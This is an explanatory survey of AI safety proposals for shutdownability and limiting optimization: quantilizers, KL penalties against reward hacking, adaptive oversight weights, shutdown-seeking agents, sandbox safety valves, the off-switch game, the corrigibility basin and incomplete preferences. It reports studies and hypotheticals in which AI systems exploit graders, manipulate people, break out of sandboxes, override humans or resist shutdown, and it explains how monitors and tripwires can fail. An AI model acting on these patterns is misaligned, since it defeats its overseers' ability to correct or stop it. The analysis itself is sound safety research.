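Where an impact penalty needs a measure of harm, a quantilizer needs a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. At *q* = 1 it samples from the whole distribution, which in this example means imitating the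 human. As *q* shrinks, it gets closer to always picking the action with the highest expected utility.

Taylor proved a limit on how much harm this can do. Write *t*(*a*) for the trusted probability of action *a*. The actions in the top fraction have a total trusted probability of *q*, so the agent divides each one's probability by *q* to make them add up to 1. It therefore never takes an action with a probability above *t*(*a*)/*q*. If each action has a cost *c*(*a*) that is missing from the utility function and is never negative, the expected cost is at most

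Σ(*t*(*a*)/*q*)*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × Σ*t*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

Drawing an action at random from the top fraction *q* of a trusted distribution can multiply the expected harm by at most 1/*q*, compared with drawing from the whole distribution. The limit is 10 times for the top 10 percent and 100 times for the top 1 percent.

In a constructed example, 2 percent of the trusted actions solve a problem well, and 1 in 10,000 causes a disaster. The utility function ranks the good solutions above ordinary actions but may rank the disastrous ones even higher.

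| Fraction *q* | Chance of a good solution | Largest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | about 20% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | at least 99% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | possibly none | 100% |

If designers want a good solution nearly every time and accept at most a 1 percent chance of disaster, *q* can be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.02. If 1 in 1,000 trusted actions caused a disaster, *q* would have to be at least 0.1 to meet the same limit, so no setting would satisfy both demands.

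The bound assumes that the missing costs are never negative. Suppose half the trusted actions have a hidden cost of 10 and the other half a hidden benefit of 10, so the average cost is zero. The bound, ten times that average, is also zero, yet a quantilizer could choose only actions with the hidden cost. The bound is also useful only if the trusted actions rarely do unnoticed harm. *When to use quantilization*, another forum post, defends a version of this assumption on the grounds that teachers may forget some failures when they write a reward function, but are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

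MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the factor of 1/*q* can compound over several decisions. If a harm requires three unusual choices in a row, a quantilizer that draws from the top 10 percent each time could make that sequence up to 1,000 times as likely as it would be if the trusted people were choosing. But a quantilizer will rarely hand its work to an agent that maximizes utility if the trusted people would almost never do so.

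A quantilizer's window can also move. *Reframing Impact*, a series of online posts, points out that a larger share of an agent's plans could be catastrophic if the agent is already powerful. If new tools let the same actions do more damage, a disaster rate of 1 in 10,000 might become 1 in 1,000, which would close the window in the example above. Designers would also need to learn the human distribution accurately. If the learned distribution made a disaster twice as likely as it is among humans, the upper limit on the quantilizer's chance of disaster would double. This doesn't create a knife edge, because the limit rises in proportion to the error.

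*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a related bound for an agent that sometimes observes the wrong reward. The agent chooses at random among *m* states where its observed reward is at least a threshold δ. If *k* of these observations are wrong, and the true reward in those states is 0, its average true reward is at least (1 − *k*/*m*)δ. If 1,000 states pass a threshold of 0.8 and 10 of them are corrupt, the guarantee is 0.792. If a threshold of 0.99 leaves 20 states, including the same 10 corrupt ones, the guarantee falls to 0.495. Lowering the threshold slightly does little harm. If 1,200 states pass at 0.75 and 10 are corrupt, the guarantee is 0.744.

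### Staying close to a base model

The penalty that engineers usually add to keep a language model close to its base model is also a dial of this kind. They use it to limit how much the model exploits errors in its reward, which usually comes from another model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective as the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>),

where *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, π is the model in training, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the base model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the base model to give each answer, taken over the new model's own answers. Engineers usually apply the penalty one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If training raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the penalty for producing it is β times the logarithm of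 4, or about 1.4β.

Optimal training would give each answer a probability proportional to its base probability times *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>. In a constructed example, the base model gives an unhelpful answer (reward 0) 89.99 percent of the time, a good answer (reward 1) 10 percent of the time, and an answer that exploits a flaw in the grader (reward 1.2) 0.01 percent of the time.

| Weight β | Unhelpful | Good | Exploit |
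|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 94% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 99% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | about 0% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.02 | about 0% | 4% | 96% |

An engineer aiming for a β of 0.1 could miss by a factor of two and still get a good answer at least 94 percent of the time. But if the grader mistakenly gives the exploit a reward of 3, no value of β produces a good answer more than about 55 percent of the time. As with the impact penalty, the range of weights that work depends on how wrong the measure is.

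Recent experiments suggest that there may sometimes be no penalty weight that works. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, on rewards from another model, using penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Judged by a stronger model used as a gold standard, the trained models exploited the rewards to a similar degree at every weight. The experiment doesn't rule out a better weight above 0.1, but varying it a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, didn't solve the problem.

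A stronger penalty can also prevent training from improving a model. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without the penalty made cheating less common among the answers that the grader accepted. Raising the penalty strength β to 0.3 cancelled this improvement and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Keeping a model close to its starting point helps only if the starting point has a better mix of honest and cheating answers than training without the penalty would produce.

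*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) identifies another limit. With any positive weight on the penalty, a model near the optimum can make bad outputs rarer only by lowering its average score, which includes the penalty. In the constructed table, for instance, even the best row has an exploit rate of 0.7 percent. The researchers used a weight of 10 in their main test with the penalty because weights of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty.

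Penalties for specific bad outcomes have given mixed results. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a larger penalty in training reduced cheating on two sets of coding problems outside the training tasks. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), researchers multiplied penalties, such as 100 points for a suspended account, by factors from 0 to 20. The models kept finding loopholes in the changed rules as long as the rules left some reward to collect. A penalty for moving too far from the base model changed this only slightly.

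### Tuning from the safe side

If some settings are both safe and useful, engineers can find one by starting with a setting so strict that the system does nothing, then loosening it until the system becomes useful. Turner and colleagues suggest this for λ. It works because a setting that is too strict only makes the system useless, whereas a fixed payoff for shutdown can cause trouble if it is either too high or too low.

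The steps must be small compared with the window. In the example with plans A and B, suppose an engineer starts at a weight of 1,001 and subtracts 10 each time. The weight eventually drops from 11, where the agent does nothing, to 1, where it carries out plan B. Halving the weight is safer. Seven halvings take a weight of 1,000 to 7.8, where the agent chooses A. Halving can't skip any window whose upper limit is more than twice its lower limit, but engineers don't know the ratio of these limits in advance unless they know something about the harmful plans.

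Armstrong and Levinstein warn of this kind of jump. Engineers might take a million steps through settings where the AI does nothing, then reach dangerous behaviour on the next one. They also describe cases with no setting in between. If people can see that an AI has done something, the news alone might affect economic policy or the future development of AI, so the AI would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

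They suggest two ways around this. Designers could exclude the AI's message to its operators from the penalty, though the message could then be dangerous. Designers could also split a task between two AIs. To aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one AI would calculate the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each would be penalised only for the impact it would have if the other were off, in which case the laser would miss anyway. This fails if the AIs can move around and detect each other.

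A weight that works can stop working when the agent becomes more capable. Suppose engineers settle on a weight of 5, and a later upgrade lets the agent gain 400 from plan B, still with an impact of 50. Plan B is now worth 150 after the penalty, against 5 for plan A, so the agent switches to B. The window of workable weights has shrunk to between about 8 and 10, and it closes if the gain reaches 500. Engineers would therefore have to return to a strict setting before every upgrade and retune from there. They would also need to notice when an agent had become more capable without an upgrade.

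A system can also adjust its own weight during use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose λ. In their design, several weaker models act as overseers and score each action. The penalty is λ times the total difference between these scores and the scores of a safe fallback action. After each action, the system updates the weight by

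λ<sub>new</sub> = λ + η(*loss* − α),

where α is the rate of harm that people will accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.1 and η at 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01. One harmful action in ten therefore keeps the weight steady.

They tested the design on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

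| Target violation rate | Actual rate | Average highest λ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | none | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | none | 54.0 |

The rewards varied a lot between runs, so the difference between the last two rows means little. Still, nobody had to guess λ in advance, and the actual rates were close to the targets. The mathematical guarantee is weak over such short runs. If a weight of 1 were enough to force the safest action everywhere, the guarantee would allow the rate to exceed its target by up to 11 percentage points after 100 steps, but by only about 0.1 after 10,000.

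A penalty also depends on the quality of its measure. According to Overman and Bayati, the weight needed for safety is at most the largest gain from leaving the fallback divided by the smallest total difference between the overseers' scores for a harmful action and for the fallback. If the largest gain is 10 and the smallest difference is 2, a weight of 5 is enough. If the smallest difference is 1, a weight of up to 10 is needed, which may also stop more of the useful actions. If the overseers score a harmful action exactly like the fallback, the penalty on it is zero at any weight.

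This kind of tuning works by finding out how much harm a setting causes. In the experiment, the weight λ began at 0, on the unsafe side, and rose only after violations. Starting with a high weight would delay the first violation, but with any target above zero, a long run of harmless actions would keep lowering the weight. With a target of zero, the weight would never fall, but it would still rise only after a violation. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

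## Can a design allow shutdown by a clear margin?

Designers can replace the exact tie with a margin, but the known ways to do this make safety depend on something else that is hard to control. An agent whose only goal is to be shut down won't resist shutdown, even if that goal is stronger or weaker than intended. But designers have to keep the off-switch out of its reach until it has done some work. An agent that is unsure what people want can gain by letting them decide whether to shut it down, though the gain shrinks as it becomes more confident. Some researchers hope that a roughly obedient agent would help people correct its remaining faults, but nobody has measured how obedient it would need to be.

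### Agents that seek shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system would be useless if it could easily reach its off-switch, so people put obstacles in the way. They might lock the switch in a safe that only a skilled codebreaker could open, and offer to open the safe once the system has finished a task. The system then does the task unless it has learned to break codes, in which case it opens the safe and switches itself off instead of using the skill against people.

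The agent's preferences don't have to sit on a knife edge, because the agent only has to value shutdown more than the alternatives. Suppose engineers want it to value shutdown at 100 and everything else at 0. If it ends up valuing shutdown at 80 and its work at 5, it still prefers shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson think engineers could train this goal by giving the agent a large reward whenever it presses a shutdown button. They expect it to be considerably harder to create the precise weighting that utility indifference requires.

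Shutdown is also easier to define than a goal like human flourishing. One possible definition is that the system's use of computing power falls below some threshold. The same goal works for any task, since people only change what they ask for in return for shutdown. But an agent rewarded during training for pressing a shutdown button may come to value the pressing itself, and then disconnect the button so it can keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the goal deeper into the reward, for instance by making all rewards negative. Martin and colleagues proved that their idealized agent chooses death in that case.

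Goldstein and Robinson also expect a shutdown-seeking agent to be less likely to pursue its goal to extremes. An agent with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it may keep counting them and making spares, using more and more resources. They call this entrenchment. A shutdown-seeking agent can't carry on after it succeeds, but it could still entrench beforehand, for example by disabling anyone who might block a second attempt if the first one failed. They reply that a fight with people would be riskier for the agent than trying the switch, and that people could end the fight by letting it shut down.

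This reply seems right for an agent that wants one permanent shutdown. But an agent that wanted a temporary shutdown might first set up defences against people who could make it permanent. An agent that regarded its copies as parts of itself might try to destroy them all, regardless of the other damage this caused.

Goldstein and Robinson think the goal's biggest advantage is that it works as a tripwire. People can't watch a released system for every dangerous skill. If each of those skills also lets the system reach its off-switch, it will shut itself down when it acquires one, and people will notice. The tripwire doesn't work on a system that has a different goal and hides it during testing, because that system has no reason to shut itself down.

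### The incentive to cause trouble

Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents because they would manipulate people into switching them off. Goldstein and Robinson divide this objection into two worries, that the manipulation might do harm and that it might succeed so often that the agent never does any work. They treat both as problems with the obstacles around the switch. If a system that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures so that its users will turn it off, the designers have lost little, and they can make misbehaviour less rewarding in the next version. For example, they could respond to it with a slow shutdown, which leaves the system barely on, with too little computing power to hasten its shutdown.

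The choice between work and trouble can have its own comfortable margin. As an invented example, suppose shutdown is worth 1 to the agent, and that value falls by 1 percent with each step of waiting. A task takes 10 steps, after which people keep their promise to shut the agent down 95 percent of the time. Trouble takes 2 steps and works with probability *r*. If either method fails, the agent stays on for good. Working is worth 0.95 × 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.86, and trouble is worth about 0.98*r*, so the agent works as long as trouble succeeds less than about 88 percent of the time.

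For a task of 100 steps, the limit falls to about 35 percent. It rises to about 86 percent if the agent is more patient and loses only 0.1 percent of the value per step. These numbers don't have to be exact, but people have to keep *r* below the limit, and a capable agent will look for the kind of trouble that works.

The reply to the manipulation objection is weakest when designers may not get the chance to learn from a failure. They can learn from disturbing pictures, but perhaps not from a system that has worked out that people always switch off anything that attacks a power grid. Goldstein and Robinson say that a decisive objection would have to show that effective obstacles are impossible, and they accept that this may be true for superintelligent systems. But anyone who relies on the proposal needs some reason to think that the obstacles will work the first time failure could be catastrophic.

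They also suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only during development, to check that the process is safe, and then releasing systems with other goals. Customers would then not have to deal with manipulative systems, but the released systems would have no tripwire.

The helpers an agent builds are another weak point. Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking agent to build safe ones, because it would face the same difficulties designing them as people face designing AI. But an agent that cares only about its own shutdown loses nothing if a helper does harm after the agent is off.

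### A safety valve with two walls

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea with two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The AI runs in the inner sandbox and works for people through a limited interface. Its primary goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal is to help people for as long as it can't shut down. The off-switch is between the two sandbox walls. Designers make the outer wall as strong as they can but keep the inner one weak enough for any AI with a worrying ability to get through.

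If designers worry about free access to the web, for example, they can set up a public page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. If they worry about manipulation, they can set puzzles about what other people are thinking and make these easier than manipulating someone.

The margin now lies between the level of ability needed to escape the inner sandbox and the level that is dangerous. On a made-up scale, escape might be at 60 and danger at 80. If developers test every new model and never raise ability by more than 15 points at a time, they will test a model between 60 and 80 before they build a dangerous one, and that model will shut itself down. A jump from 58 to 85 would skip this range, so developers would build a dangerous model without first seeing a weaker one shut itself down.

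Conitzer states this as an informal theorem. Developers will never create a dangerous AI if

- there is such a gap below every dangerous combination of abilities,
- they test an AI inside the gap before trying anything stronger,
- that AI immediately breaks out and presses the switch, and
- they then stop building stronger systems.

He calls these assumptions "rather strong". The last one looks especially doubtful, because a company could strengthen the inner sandbox and start again. On the made-up scale, raising the escape level from 60 to 70 would halve the gap.

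The AI might also press the switch late. If earlier training taught it to complete every objective it receives, it could put off shutdown until it had finished its secondary task. Or it might solve a puzzle only after years of service, when people had come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

### The off-switch game

A shutdown-seeking agent has a goal that people don't share. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

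Let π(*U*) be the probability that she allows an action worth *U*. With E again standing for expected value, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}.

The robot has a reason to keep its off-switch working if Δ is positive. This requires the actions she blocks to be harmful on average, since otherwise the robot would do better to act at once. The actions she allows must also be beneficial on average, since otherwise the robot would do better to switch itself off.

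If a person allows exactly those actions that are good for her, waiting for her decision is always at least as good as the robot's alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60 percent of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Because asking is better by 8, it would still be the better choice if Rob's estimates were slightly off, and no quantities have to balance exactly.

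The gain comes from what her decision reveals. If she pressed the switch at random, the value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and being off, which can't exceed the higher of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case with the indifference that Soares and colleagues found.

### How confidence shrinks the margin

People sometimes judge wrongly, and this matters more when the robot is surer that its action is good. In a constructed example, an action is worth 1 with probability *p*, which is at least one half, and −1 otherwise. The person misjudges it with probability *e*. If the robot waits, she allows a good action with probability *p*(1 − *e*) and a bad one with probability (1 − *p*)*e*. Waiting is therefore worth *p* − *e*, while acting at once is worth 2*p* − 1, so waiting is better when *e* is below 1 − *p*.

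| Robot's confidence *p* | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she errs 5% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1% |

A robot can move down this table quickly as it learns. Suppose its confidence that an action is good starts at 0.6, and it then makes four independent observations, each three times as likely if the action is good as if it is bad. Its confidence rises to about 0.992, and the margin falls from 0.4 to about 0.008.

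A robot that overrides the person may still be taking her answer into account. If the robot starts out 99 percent confident that an action is right, and someone who errs 5 percent of the time says no, its confidence drops to about 84 percent, so it still favours acting. A second, independent no would lower its confidence to about 22 percent.

Neth makes the same point with the hotel. Rob now believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking Alice and following her answer is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking and following it is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better by not asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. Her answer can mislead because the line is noisy, she is lying, or she is deceiving herself. With an error rate of 2 percent, Rob would lose nothing by hearing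 her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the person overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is the value of the information in her decision, and the second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term goes to zero as the robot's uncertainty σ goes to zero.

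For example, suppose the person perceives the action's value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and allows the action if it looks positive. The robot expects the action to be worth 1. If the robot's uncertainty σ is 2, it gains about 0.32 by waiting. It loses about 0.02 if σ is 1, and about 0.13 if σ is 0.5. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes the limiting case, where the robot has no uncertainty and the person sometimes errs, so deferring is never the best choice. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), five statistics determine what the robot does, whatever its beliefs and however irrational the person is.

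Sometimes a robot should override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. The danger is that the robot may be overconfident. In a constructed example, a robot is 99 percent sure in cases where it is right only 70 percent of the time. Acting at once would yield 0.4 on average, while waiting for a decision from someone who errs 5 percent of the time would yield 0.65.

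Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduces the robot's value more when it has more actions to choose from.

The margin also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If *p* stays at 0.99 but a bad action has a payoff of −50 instead of −1, waiting is better as long as the person is wrong less than about a third of the time. An agent that takes rare disasters seriously can therefore be confident that its action is good and still have good reason to defer, which fits Thorstad's point that a request to stop can be alarming evidence.

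### When the agent's model is wrong

This wider margin exists only if the agent counts the disaster as a loss, and Carey's faulty system counts it as a gain because its sign is reversed. In his basic game, which has no off-switch, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to people and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what they want. The faulty version takes the risky action whatever people tell it, and the resulting losses outweigh everything people can gain from the working version.

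An off-switch doesn't help if the system can choose whether to obey it. As in the off-switch game, the system is uncertain about people's wishes and learns about them from instructions, but it uses the wrong formula to value what it learns. The more clearly people signal that the risky action would be a disaster, the more the system expects to gain from taking it. Hard-coded obedience helps because people can then ask for the safe action and switch off any system that disobeys. But the faulty system still avoids the off-switch whenever it can, unless it receives a compensating reward.

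A system may not detect such a fault by checking its own predictions. Milli and colleagues propose that an agent obey people for a trial period and keep obeying them if its model fails to predict their choices. Carey imagines a system that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. When people choose the good action, the system's prediction counts as correct, so it passes the check and from then on performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the system would ignore every later request to shut down.

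Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module with code that people can verify, so that shutdown works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. The system should have no incentive to remove or ignore this module and a small incentive to keep it, which would provide the margin designers want. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't supply a design.

Neth's objections apply even without a programming error. Whether Rob asks Alice depends on its prior, the beliefs it starts with. The off-switch game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to write down a correct reward function, but Neth thinks a correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to specify.

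He also doubts that agents will always value information. The theorem that free information never makes an agent worse off assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real agents can at best approximate it. An agent that sees any chance of updating wrongly should refuse free information in some situations.

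*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that even with a perfectly rational human, an AI sometimes avoids shutdown when the two have different information. For instance, the AI might know that the human would block an action only because she can't see why it is good. Surprisingly, letting them exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less.

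These results rule out a guarantee, which is a high standard. At any level of the agent's confidence short of certainty, the off-switch game tolerates a range of human error, so it isn't a knife-edge solution. But designers don't directly control the width of that range, and it is narrow when the agent is confident and wrong, which is when people most need the switch. Neth adds that misleading answers are common and one failure to defer could be catastrophic.

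### The basin of attraction

In his post *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) argues that designers only have to get close to the right agent. He has in mind an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. It turns off when she presses the off-switch because she wants it to, not because of "delicately balanced incentives". Christiano thinks this doesn't require an accurate model of her, since an agent can know little about people and still predict that they want the off-switch to work and don't want to hear lies.

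He then argues that such an agent will tend to improve. Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, including any distortions, but a corrigible agent would build successors that share the overseer's, because it knows she would want its rough picture of her preferences to become more accurate. Many different starting points therefore lead to the same place, and Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction. He contrasts walking along a balance beam with walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a misstep doesn't end in a fall. Small departures shrink, which is the reverse of Harrod's instability.

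An agent's error shrinks if people and agents correct errors faster than new ones appear. In an invented model, an agent starts with an error of 0.1 and stops cooperating if its error exceeds 0.15. Each round of development removes a fixed fraction of the error and adds 0.02. If each round removes half, the error falls towards 0.04. If each round removes only a tenth, the error rises towards 0.2, and the agent stops cooperating in the seventh round.

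Christiano accepts that some small changes to an agent would make it unsafe, and wants designs in which the likely changes are harmless. He thinks an agent is fragile if it defers only because deferring serves long-term values it shares with the overseer. A slight difference in those values could make the two adversaries, and he thinks the framework behind the off-switch game has the same weakness. He sets aside the question of whether a learned model of the overseer will work in unfamiliar situations, but suggests training on deliberately difficult cases as the most plausible answer.

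Jeremy Gillen's criticism in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) centres on that question. He compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must deliver a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks and drag, which the builders can fix, but they can prepare for the storm only if they understand how it differs from the lake.

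For AI, the equivalent of the storm is the situation after a system has run many large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own goals. A system that wants to satisfy its developers now might stop wanting to after enough reflection. Developers can train away the faults they see, but they often can't tell whether they have removed the cause or only taught the system to pass the test. Gillen expects this training to fix the visible problems quickly and then stall. The system can't help much, because it too can only guess how it will change.

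Commenters asked why a system couldn't notice a problem as it arose and report it while it still wanted to. Gillen agreed that this could happen but thought most such changes would be too quick, just as a person who realizes that a habit works against them usually stops endorsing it at once. One commenter replied that people keep habits long after they stop endorsing them, and that people often lose their religion in stages. Gillen accepted the religious example as a decent analogy. Much of the disagreement is about the period in which a system knows about a fault and still wants people to fix it, since self-correction depends on having such a period.

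Gillen judges the iterative path "near guaranteed to fail". He bases this estimate on imagining many designs that would pass every available test and go wrong later, not on measurement, and he admits that this method could overstate the risk. The estimate is still a reason to doubt that the basin is broad.

Wei Dai raised a different problem in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). The overseer may be mistaken about what is valuable, or unwilling to hear arguments against her views, and an agent that faithfully follows her preferences will preserve those faults. This problem matters less for shutdown alone, because an agent can let its overseer switch it off even if her values are poor. A commenter's suggestion that the basin might be thick in some directions and very thin in others is more relevant to shutdown. An agent could tolerate large errors about most of its overseer's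 wishes but only very small ones about whether she may stop it.

Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an agent's only goal, also relies on a basin of this kind. According to a summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks or training runs, has followed. The width of the basin is therefore unknown. Researchers could begin to measure it by deliberately giving agents faults of different sizes, letting them help train their successors, and recording which faults shrink. The results might not carry over to much more capable agents, for the reason Gillen gives.

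## Do incomplete preferences remove the need for an exact balance?

Incomplete preferences remove the need to make stopping worth exactly as much as carrying on. If an agent doesn't rank short trajectories against long ones, making either kind better or worse doesn't give it a preference between them. But the agent must also ignore how its choices change the chances of an early or late shutdown. It can fall slightly short of this when little is at stake, but the margin for error shrinks as the stakes rise.

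### The gap that engineers are asking for

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that the behaviour engineers want from an agent requires incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent can discover 5 or 10 facts if people let it carry on, and 3 facts if they shut it down early. Engineers want it to make some effort to discover 10 facts rather than 5, so that it is useful, but no effort to prevent or cause early shutdown, so that it is safe. If we infer preferences from what an agent makes an effort to bring about, this agent prefers 10 facts to 5 but has no preference between either of those outcomes and early shutdown. This is a preferential gap, which makes the agent's preferences incomplete.

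The argument concerns the preferences that behaviour reveals. A planning program with incomplete preferences written into it could still act as if they were complete, because its behaviour also depends on how it chooses between options it can't rank.

To produce such gaps, Thornley would train agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), which has two parts:

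1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

For example, a POST-agent that earns money for its user reliably picks a two-step trajectory that earns $5 over one that earns $4. But it chooses at random between a two-step trajectory that earns $4 and any three-step trajectory, even one that earns $3 million. The agent ranks three-step trajectories separately from two-step ones, so a higher payoff only moves a three-step trajectory up the three-step ranking. An indifferent agent would have a single ranking that includes both lengths.

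POST places few constraints on the agent's preferences between trajectories of the same length. Thornley argues that people could shut the agent down even if it cared only about paperclips. He has to rule out agents that value resisting shutdown for its own sake, but almost any other goal will do. He presents POST as a third line of defence, in case engineers fail to make both agents that always do what people want and agents that reliably dislike resisting shutdown.

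### Choices between lotteries

One worry is that an agent that chooses at random between different lengths might also choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. Thornley replies that capable agents never choose between options that each guarantee a different length. Allowing shutdown might give an agent a 99 percent chance of stopping after one step and a 1 percent chance of stopping after two, while resisting reverses these chances, so both lengths are possible either way. He calls such options same-length lotteries, however different their probabilities.

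He thinks any competent agent will see its choices this way. An agent that gave some length a probability of exactly zero could never raise that probability by ordinary updating, whatever evidence it saw. It might also accept a bet that would lose it everything if that length came about and gain it nothing otherwise.

The next step extends POST from trajectories to lotteries. Thornley wants the agent to have preferences only between same-length lotteries, a condition he calls POSL. Engineers could train this directly, but he also derives it from POST and three further assumptions:

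- If the agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers at least one possible trajectory of the first to at least one of the second.
- Its preferences never run in a circle.
- If it has any preference between lotteries whose lengths partly overlap, it has one in the clearest cases, where one lottery gives a trajectory it prefers in nearly all circumstances and never gives one it likes less.

The first assumption rules out preferences between lotteries that have no lengths in common. More surprisingly, the other two rule out preferences between lotteries whose lengths partly overlap. In a simplified version of the proof, the agent cares about dollars, three circumstances are equally likely, and being better in two of them counts as a clear case.

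| Option | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, one step | $3, one step | $3, one step |
| B | $2, one step | $2, one step | $5, two steps |
| C | $1, one step | $4, two steps | $4, two steps |
| D | $3, two steps | $3, two steps | $3, two steps |
| E | $5, one step | $2, two steps | $2, two steps |
| F | $4, one step | $4, one step | $1, two steps |

A gives a better trajectory than B in two of the three circumstances, and the agent can't compare the two trajectories in the third. If that were enough for the agent to prefer A to B, by the same reasoning it would also prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A. To avoid this cycle, the agent must have no preference even between A and B.

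POSL creates a sharp boundary at zero probability. An agent that gives two-step trajectories a one-in-a-billion chance under each option may have a firm preference between the options, but if it rounds that chance to zero under only one of them, it has no preference and chooses at random. A program that discards very small probabilities could therefore sometimes resist shutdown. The boundary is easy to avoid because any positive probability is enough, but engineers would have to make sure that the agent never rounds to zero.

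### Refusing to pay for a shift

POSL alone doesn't stop an agent from giving something up to live longer. To prevent this, Thornley adds a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS). He illustrates it with an ice cream shop that gives you a free ice cream and picks the flavour by spinning a wheel. You have no preference between any of the flavours on the wheel. The server offers to bias the spin towards one of them for a dollar. You refuse, and you would also refuse if, instead of charging a dollar, the server made one flavour slightly blander.

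More generally, suppose an agent has no preference between the possible results of a lottery. It then rejects any other lottery that makes at least one result worse and none better, no matter how that lottery changes the probabilities. Applying this to trajectory lengths gives Neutrality. The agent reliably chooses option X over option Y if X is at least as good for each possible length and better for at least one. The probabilities of the lengths don't matter, as long as every length is possible under both options.

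Thornley expects ordinary training to instil ILPACS. If an agent chooses at random between two identical cups of coffee, its user presumably doesn't care which one it brings. The user would object if the agent bribed the barista to give it the right-hand cup more often, so training would discourage the bribe.

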